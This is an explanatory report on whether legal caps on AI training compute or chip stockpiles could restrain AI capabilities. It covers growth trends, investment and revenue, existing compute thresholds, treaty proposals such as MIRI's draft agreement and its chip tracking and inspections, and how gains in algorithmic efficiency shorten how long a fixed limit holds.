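# Whether limits on AI compute or chip stockpiles can restrain AI capabilities while investment, demand and rivalry persist

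## Compute, capability and the forces behind their growth

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build their most capable models by running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips. Regulators can count both, so several proposals for slowing AI would cap one or the other. A government might ban training any model with more than a set number of calculations, or limit how many AI chips a company or country can hold.

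Suppose a government set such a cap tomorrow, at the size of the largest training run known today. AI companies would still have their chips and researchers, investors would still want a return, customers would still pay more for a better model, and rival states would still not want to fall behind. AI capabilities might then stop rising, rise more slowly, or keep rising by a route the cap does not cover. Which of these happens depends on exactly what the government has capped, and explaining that requires a few definitions.

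"Compute" means the computing work that goes into AI models, or the hardware that does it. The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Analysts measure a training run's size in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimates that 1,000 H100s working for two months at 30% of peak speed perform on the order of 10^24 FLOP (more exactly, about 1.6 × 10^24). Because AI chips differ so much, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents by comparing their speed with the H100's.

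Companies use compute mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well on its data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. More compute for either can raise capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that larger training runs still improve models, and that letting a model do more computing before it answers has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

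### Three quantities a limit can target

The first quantity is the compute used in one training run. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the assumptions above, that would take roughly 300,000 H100s running for two months.

A limit could instead target the chip stockpile, meaning all the AI chips that a company, a country or the world has installed or stored. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps only 16 million of those were running, because installation takes time.

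A limit could instead target the amount added to the stockpile each year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold that year.

Limiting one of these quantities can leave the others free to grow. At 30% of peak speed, 16 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, some 300 times the size of the Grok 4 run. A ban on larger runs than Grok 4's would therefore leave more than 99% of the world's AI computing free for other work, including many runs just under the limit. If the stockpile were capped instead, companies could still move chips from serving customers to training. A cap on yearly additions would still let the stockpile grow. If chipmakers' sales were held to their 2025 rate of about 13 million H100-equivalents a year, the stockpile would grow from 20 million to about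 60 million in three years, ignoring chips that wear out.

### Effective compute

Even a perfectly enforced cap on training runs leaves something free to grow. Researchers describe it with a simple identity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods and data have reduced the training compute needed for a given capability since a chosen date. If a capability that required 4 × 10^25 FLOP at that date now requires 10^25, the efficiency is 4. Epoch AI explains this as a larger compute budget, since the developer can get as far as if it had bought more chips.

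In one hypothetical scenario, training runs are capped at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency doubles every year. In another, there is no cap and training runs grow fivefold a year.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 1 | 10^26 |
| After three years, with the cap | 10^26 | 8 | 8 × 10^26 |
| After three years, without the cap | 1.25 × 10^28 | 8 | 10^29 |

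The cap holds only the first factor, physical compute, constant. In this example, that still reduces three-year growth in effective compute from 1,000-fold to 8-fold. But the example assumes that efficiency doubles each year. Epoch AI's best guess is that it rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, developers under the cap would still get a 1,000-fold gain in three years.

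The identity is a simplification, as Epoch AI admits. It assumes an improvement is worth the same factor at every size of run, but some improvements seem to help large runs more than small ones. To the extent that they do, a cap on run size also holds back part of the second factor. The formula leaves out inference.

### How fast compute has grown

The fivefold yearly growth in the table is the measured trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The cost of training has risen 3.5× a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Together, these two rates imply that compute grows about 5× a year (3.5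 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2).

The recent evidence for that trend is weak, though. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and its July 2026 list still had Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. If the trend had held, someone would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then, and perhaps someone did without disclosing it. But Epoch AI's newsletter on efficiency also says that capabilities improved over the past year "without much training compute growth", and gives better data as the more likely explanation. If that is right, limits on training compute target an input that has recently mattered less than its long record suggests.

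The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing power equal to an estimated 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. xAI trained Grok 3 on its predecessor, Colossus 1, which started with just over 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 could repeat the whole training run for the later Grok 4 in about two weeks at 30% of its peak speed. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

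The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute each year through 2025 while the world's stock tripled, which was possible because it started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and its closest competitor, Anthropic, together used only 15–20% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. If the top two start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share will reach about 80% within five years. Until then, a limit on new chips would not constrain them much, because they could keep outbidding other users for existing chips. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production.

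Growth at this pace may slow even without legal limits. In an earlier newsletter, Epoch AI argued that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They fund a tenfold step, then wait for the returns before deciding on the next. Each step also takes about a year longer to build than the last, as developers move from renting chips to constructing power plants and chip factories. The argument is sensible and the slowdown may well come, but OpenAI's spending growth has so far shown no sign of it. Its spending grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and the company's president has since testified that it would triple in 2026, to $50 billion. Estimating a cap's effect therefore requires comparing it with this uncertain path rather than assuming that growth would otherwise continue at its current pace.

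### What drives the growth

A driver here means a force that keeps AI development going regardless of limits on compute or chip stockpiles. Investment is the easiest driver to measure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. The four companies plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion over the full year, up from a little over $640 billion planned when the year began. Not all of this is for AI, but most of it goes on chips and data centres.

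AI spending has begun to strain even Google, Meta and Amazon. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the three companies together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, then lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026), but kept its spending plan. Bank of America expects the large data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

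Customer demand is the next driver, and the best gauge of what customers will pay is the revenue of the two leading independent developers. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a public sale of shares. Citing the filing, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports another $16.96 billion in the third quarter and an annualized pace of $81 billion by 31 October, which projects recent sales over a full year and is not revenue already earned. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing but not of the interim ones, so the 2026 figures are best treated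 as unaudited.

OpenAI's only audited revenue figure is $13.07 billion for 2025, which became public through a leak that the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The other figures are unaudited and second-hand. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the year before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), from the smaller outlet EconoTimes, reports that annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, and that revenue for the quarter was almost 20% below the company's own projections. OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently, so ranking one against the other means little, but there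 is little doubt that both have grown several-fold in a year.

Governments affect the growth of compute partly through the permits they require for construction. US federal environmental reviews took around 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, which could delay a chip factory by longer than it takes to build. Epoch AI expected such reviews to matter less in the current political climate, and noted that a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project could shorten schedules further. A government that caps training runs may therefore also be speeding up the construction of data centres.

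Rivalry between the United States and China pushes in the same direction, though its effect is harder to quantify. The United States forbids the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but LaC News24 notes that the rules do not stop those companies from using them remotely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with on the order of 10^24 FLOP, and xAI's training run for Grok 4, some months later, was more than a hundred times larger. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek's models were not too far behind the leaders in quality. This keeps pressure on both countries, because a government that holds back its own developers has to consider how close its competitor is.

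Companies watch each other in much the same way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't unilaterally slow frontier AI development and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI helps it build the next generation of AI.

### The loop from revenue to chips to models

These drivers reinforce one another. A better model attracts customers, their payments buy chips, and the chips train a better model. Anthropic's accounts illustrate this cycle. At the end of September 2026, the company had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 nine months earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. A year earlier, it had spent two dollars on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to the figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s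 IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that the company's stated strategy is to put revenue back into research, talent and computing.

Investors are funding this growth before revenue can pay for it. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and another $26 billion from a group of companies that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Several of these companies earn the money back through their business with Anthropic. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models to their customers, and they also compete with it.

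A training limit would break this loop between the chips and the larger model. Customers could keep paying for existing models, and companies could keep spending that money on chips for inference, experiments and training runs below the limit. A cap on the chip stockpile would break the loop one step earlier, between the money and the chips, and leave a company with cash to spend on getting more out of the hardware it has. In either case, some of the money is already promised. Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026), and $70.7 billion of that is due within a year. Unless the contracts release it, Anthropic would still owe those sums under a training limit and would need another paying use for the chips.

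## The proposed limits and how they would work

No compute threshold now in law would bar Anthropic or any other developer from training a model because of its size. The existing thresholds determine which developers must report on their models or assess their risks, and developers that cross them can keep training. A cap would make training above the limit illegal, but so far such caps exist only as proposals.

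### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows the EU to change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26.

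California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change to the model. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. If later training didn't count, a developer could stay under the threshold by doing a modest first run and a very large second one.

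New York has largely copied California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The threshold is 10^26 operations, as in California. The original version also required the model to cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version follows California's definition. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law puts developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue in a separate class and does not cover companies that only use or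 host other developers' models.

These duties cost little compared with the training runs that trigger them. Using 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 60,000 H100s running for two months, and a developer that can pay for that can also pay for a transparency report. The thresholds are therefore unlikely to slow training much. However, a future cap could build on their legal definition of what to count and on some practice in collecting the figures. Ansari makes a similar point about a US executive order of October 2023, which required reports from developers and cloud companies above certain sizes. A new order revoked it in January 2025, but it had shown that a government can administer such reporting.

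But developers report these figures themselves, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check them. The thresholds can also miss dangerous models. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day also pose significant catastrophic risk.

### Early drafts of a cap

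Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one of the first treaties for a global compute cap, with two thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit developing, deploying, possessing or using any civilian or military system. Because the ban covers use, it would take existing products off the market. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, already exceeded the upper threshold more than tenfold.

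The draft gives much less detail on enforcement. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware, accept the need for independent inspection, and negotiate the creation of an international agency later. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap because, according to the draft, dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a looser limit in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In his worked example, states cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a finished system may run at 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at peak. His training cap is about twice the size of the Grok 4 run, so it would leave today's largest known models legal and limit only further growth. The Miotti and Wasil cap is a thousand times lower and would undo several years of growth. The size of that gap suggests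 that no one knows much about where the danger begins.

### What the MIRI agreement would ban

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full fifteen-article treaty for a coalition of states led by the United States and China. They call its numbers best guesses that need further study.

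The treaty sorts training runs by size. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first report the run to the treaty's technical body, open all code and data to its staff, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors can refuse. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can halt it if the model shows worrying capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, though the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

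Existing models need a separate rule, because otherwise a developer could keep training a large model from before the treaty. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were or would soon be free for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people running those. Their treaty lets people run existing models but bans further training of them beyond 10^23 FLOP. Companies could therefore keep selling access to their current models, which leaves much of today's customer demand unaffected.

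Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which leaves it unclear how to count operations in the shorter, faster number formats common in modern training. The MIRI treaty counts either the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to shorter formats.

The 10^24 FLOP limit is below what developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a lower figure to leave a margin for better methods. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. As a precedent for a cap below existing levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens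 of capital ships.

The last column of this table uses the same assumptions as before, two months at 30% of peak speed, with rounded results.

| Law or proposal | Line (FLOP) | What happens above the line | H100s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties to assess and reduce risk and report incidents | 6,000 |
| California and New York | 10^26 | Transparency duties | 60,000 |
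| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Required safeguards | 1 |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | Ban on development and use | 600 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban on training | 600,000 |
| MIRI agreement | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring | 6 |
| MIRI agreement | 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models | 60 |
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 | Ban on training | 600 |

### Moving chips to declared sites

A run that needs only 600 chips is easy to hide in a world with millions of them, so most of the MIRI agreement concerns the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, linked at more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or networked to work on one job. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to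 that of a well-funded university laboratory.

Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find these clusters, list them and bring them to declared sites. They would submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips later would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

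Owners keep their chips. A large data centre can stay where it is if its owner admits inspectors and their equipment. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues derive the figure of 16 from the training limits. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s, running at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format, would need 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

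That reasoning assumes small clusters work alone. If someone could link 100 of them with no loss of efficiency, the two years would shrink to about a week. The treaty forbids this, and inspectors would have to detect it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already warned that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, and that a government trying to cheat would have good reason to spread its training across sites.

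Chips are harder to find in smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect detection to become quite difficult. For small clusters, governments would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting, police work and informers. The proposed threshold of 16 chips is well within the range where Scher and colleagues expect detection to be difficult, and they say the technical body might need to lower it to 8.

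### New chips and inspections

The treaty allows AI chip production to continue, with no fixed ceiling on the world's stockpile, as long as inspectors can follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. They would monitor the manufacture of the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on), then packaging, testing, sale and installation. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

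Member states could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Chipmaking equipment would face stricter rules, even between members, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can go on producing for many. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, and therefore how much is added to the stockpile. Scher and colleagues include this limit so that no country can build up spare capacity, leave the treaty and race ahead.

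Inspectors at the declared sites must then find out what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, power measurements and the operator's records, and could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they cannot tell whether a site is obeying the rules, the site must switch off its AI chips.

One of the more promising checks limits the speed of connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas during inference a group of chips mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still serve customers, but it could not usefully join a larger training run. They think engineers could build these groups with minor changes to existing equipment.

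Suspicions about an undeclared site can lead to a "challenge inspection". The country concerned must open the site within 24 hours, though no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom member states must offer asylum. If a country develops superintelligence in defiance of the treaty, the penalties start with measures such as sanctions and extend, as a last resort, to military attacks on its data centres.

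### Who may change the numbers

Every number in the treaty could become outdated, so the technical body would test new models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of compute can now achieve. If developers learned to do with 10^23 FLOP what used to take 10^24, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately, as long as waiting would pose a security risk. The head could change the size limit for unmonitored clusters in the same way. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and any council member could veto the approval.

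Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it protects the limits from governments under short-term pressure to loosen them. But the rule would also let either government veto a permanent tightening, a drawback they do not dwell on. A fixed limit will need tightening if methods keep improving, and the treaty would ban research into more efficient training partly so that this is needed less often. Miotti and Wasil's yearly conference would involve many more states, which might make agreement even slower.

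### Why proponents choose compute

A data centre is harder to share or copy than a training method or a model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted). A better method can fit in a short document, and anyone who obtains the weights can easily copy them. Ansari sums up the usual case for limiting compute in three properties. Governments can detect compute, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. They can deny it to someone by withholding chips. They can also count it, so a treaty can state a number that both sides can check.

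The small number of suppliers makes this easier, because a government that wanted to track every new AI chip would have relatively few factories to watch. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three of its plants support the process behind most AI chips. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain, and Ansari warns that the period in which production remains this concentrated is getting shorter.

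Counting chips is easier than counting the FLOP they perform. There are several designs for meters inside the chip that would record its operations or stop it at a limit, but Ansari says they still need research. He cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Software can also infer whether a cluster is training AI from signals such as power use and network traffic. It has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model with cooperative operators, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

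Inspectors could fill some of these gaps. Scher and Thiergart note that a treaty could send people to count chips and install cameras immediately, while most of the other methods they reviewed need years of development. The MIRI agreement therefore depends much more on access to buildings than on verification features built into chips. Access is a political question, because the United States and China would each have to let the other's officials into some of their most valuable commercial sites. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have secured such inspections, but they add that these precedents show only that such measures are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

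### The authors' claim and their doubts

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the claim word for word in a paper published in July in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference. The claim applies to the whole package, including the research ban, not to a training cap alone. It is an expert judgement supported by arguments rather than a quantitative model, and no one has tried such a regime or anything close to it.

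Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence merely by running, so their treaty can leave inference largely alone and concentrate on training. If a model that can do much of the work of AI research already exists when the treaty begins, they say, governments would have to control what the model is doing as well as what developers are training. Inspectors would find that much harder, because research and ordinary customer service both look like inference from the outside. The case for leaving inference largely alone therefore depends on whether the August 2025 judgement still holds.

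A related concern in the paper is that AI methods may change. The plan assumes that progress will continue to require large training runs, but the paper cites early signs of change in OpenAI's o-series models, which do better when they compute for longer before answering. A different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips would be worse for the treaty, since most of its controls depend on AI development needing many chips.

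Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, and they do not expect the two to sign such a treaty without preliminary steps. They outline a gradual route in which the two governments first track chips at home and share limited information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Meanwhile, companies would keep installing chips in more places, and Scher and colleagues expect each delay to make the chips harder to find.

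## How better algorithms weaken a fixed training limit

Even if inspectors found every chip, a fixed training limit would weaken over time. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer FLOP, so a run just under the limit produces a better model each year. How long the limit can restrain capabilities depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve.

### How long a limit holds

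Call the limit L, and suppose that a model with some capability needs R times as much compute today. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the same capability will need R × L / g^t FLOP after t years. A permitted run can match the model once that figure has fallen to L, which happens when g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = ln R / ln g

The MIRI agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is 500 times that limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a permitted run would match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, this would take about 2.7 years, and if it grows sixtyfold, about 1.5 years.

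How long a limit lasts grows only with the logarithm of R, so a much stricter limit doesn't last much longer. Cutting the limit to 10^23 FLOP would add about two years if efficiency triples each year, one year if it grows tenfold and seven months if it grows sixtyfold.

Starting from Grok 4 may also overstate how long the limit would hold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month later with similar performance and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. That makes R about 100, so the limit would hold for two years at the tenfold rate. But the people who propose these limits worry about models more dangerous than any that exist. If such a model would take 100 times Grok 4's compute with today's methods, R is 50,000 and the limit holds for 4.7 years at the same rate.

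The formula assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its old rate after the limit takes effect, although the limit might slow the research. It also assumes that methods that made large training runs more efficient help small ones just as much. If either assumption overstates the efficiency gains, the limit will last longer than the formula implies. It would fail sooner if AI models sped up the research. The value of g is also uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

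### Why estimates of g run from 3 to 60

The familiar estimate of a threefold efficiency gain each year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools their result with three others, reports it as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.7-fold a year. Even this best-known estimate is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the 95% confidence interval with updated data runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

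Studies based on benchmark scores tend to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests on one numerical scale, which makes it possible to compare models that were never evaluated on the same test. Its main estimate of progress is sixfold a year, and two other ways of analysing the data gave tenfold and twentyfold.

The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI (2025). Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that uses his subjective weights gives a fall of about 60-fold. The lines vary widely, and one implies 30,000-fold a year. After considering other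 evidence, Scher expects about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Scher says he measures catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for an already demonstrated capability falls. This differs from frontier progress, which is how much better the best possible model becomes if compute stays the same. Catching up is probably easier because followers know the capability is achievable, often have some idea how to achieve it, and can train on the stronger model's output text.

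Because Grok 4 already exists, the catch-up rate is the right one for estimating when a run permitted under a training limit could match it. Once permitted runs have caught up with the best existing model, developers have no larger model to imitate, and further gains depend on the frontier rate. An estimate like Scher's might therefore be fairly accurate for the first year or two of a limit but inaccurate for later years.

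Better data also weakens a training limit, because a company can buy and clean data without coming close to the limit. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. It attributes most of the gain to better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

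*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) reaches a much lower figure by separating these sources. Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open project that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. He suggests that a plausible split is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the chips and 8-fold from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes wrote the piece quickly and warns that he is no expert, but the prices are public and the calculation is easy to check.

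### Gains that appear only in large runs

Some of the measured algorithmic progress may be a by-product of growing compute. Byrnes imagines developers who switch to a new model design in 2018 and then train it in larger and larger runs without ever improving it. If the new design's advantage over the old one grows tenfold with scale, the usual statistics will show tenfold algorithmic progress during a period when nobody invented anything.

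The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needs less training compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total efficiency gain since the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. The other methods they tested added little.

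At that scale, the gain comes to 2.23-fold a year. Epoch AI takes the result seriously but notes that the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

If gains depend on scale, holding compute fixed also holds back much of g. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents an extreme version of this in a simple model. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. Capability rises in proportion to A as long as A is smaller than T. Beyond that point, there is no compute left for better algorithms to use, and capability stays at T². In this model, a training limit would eventually halt progress, however clever the researchers were. The paper adds that researchers under a lasting limit might turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some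 extent.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also credits compute with most of the progress at the frontier, finding that compute there grew nearly 5,000-fold while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where a limit of 10^24 FLOP would put every developer. The paper also finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability, so a less efficient developer could gain a good deal under a limit by learning what its rivals already know.

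Small training runs have kept improving. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a well-known knowledge test. From that comparison, Epoch AI calculates an improvement of twofold to fivefold a year. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. Some of that gain comes from fitting the software to one kind of chip and would not carry over, and Byrnes argues that such tuning always reaches a limit.

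The table shows what each estimate would mean for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, if the rate held.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Years until a permitted run matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes (from his nanochat figures) | Cost of matching GPT-2, leaving out cheaper hardware | 1.9× | 9.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods tested in small runs, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2× | 7.7 |
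| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores | 6× | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including later stages | 10× | 2.7 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2.2 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.5 |

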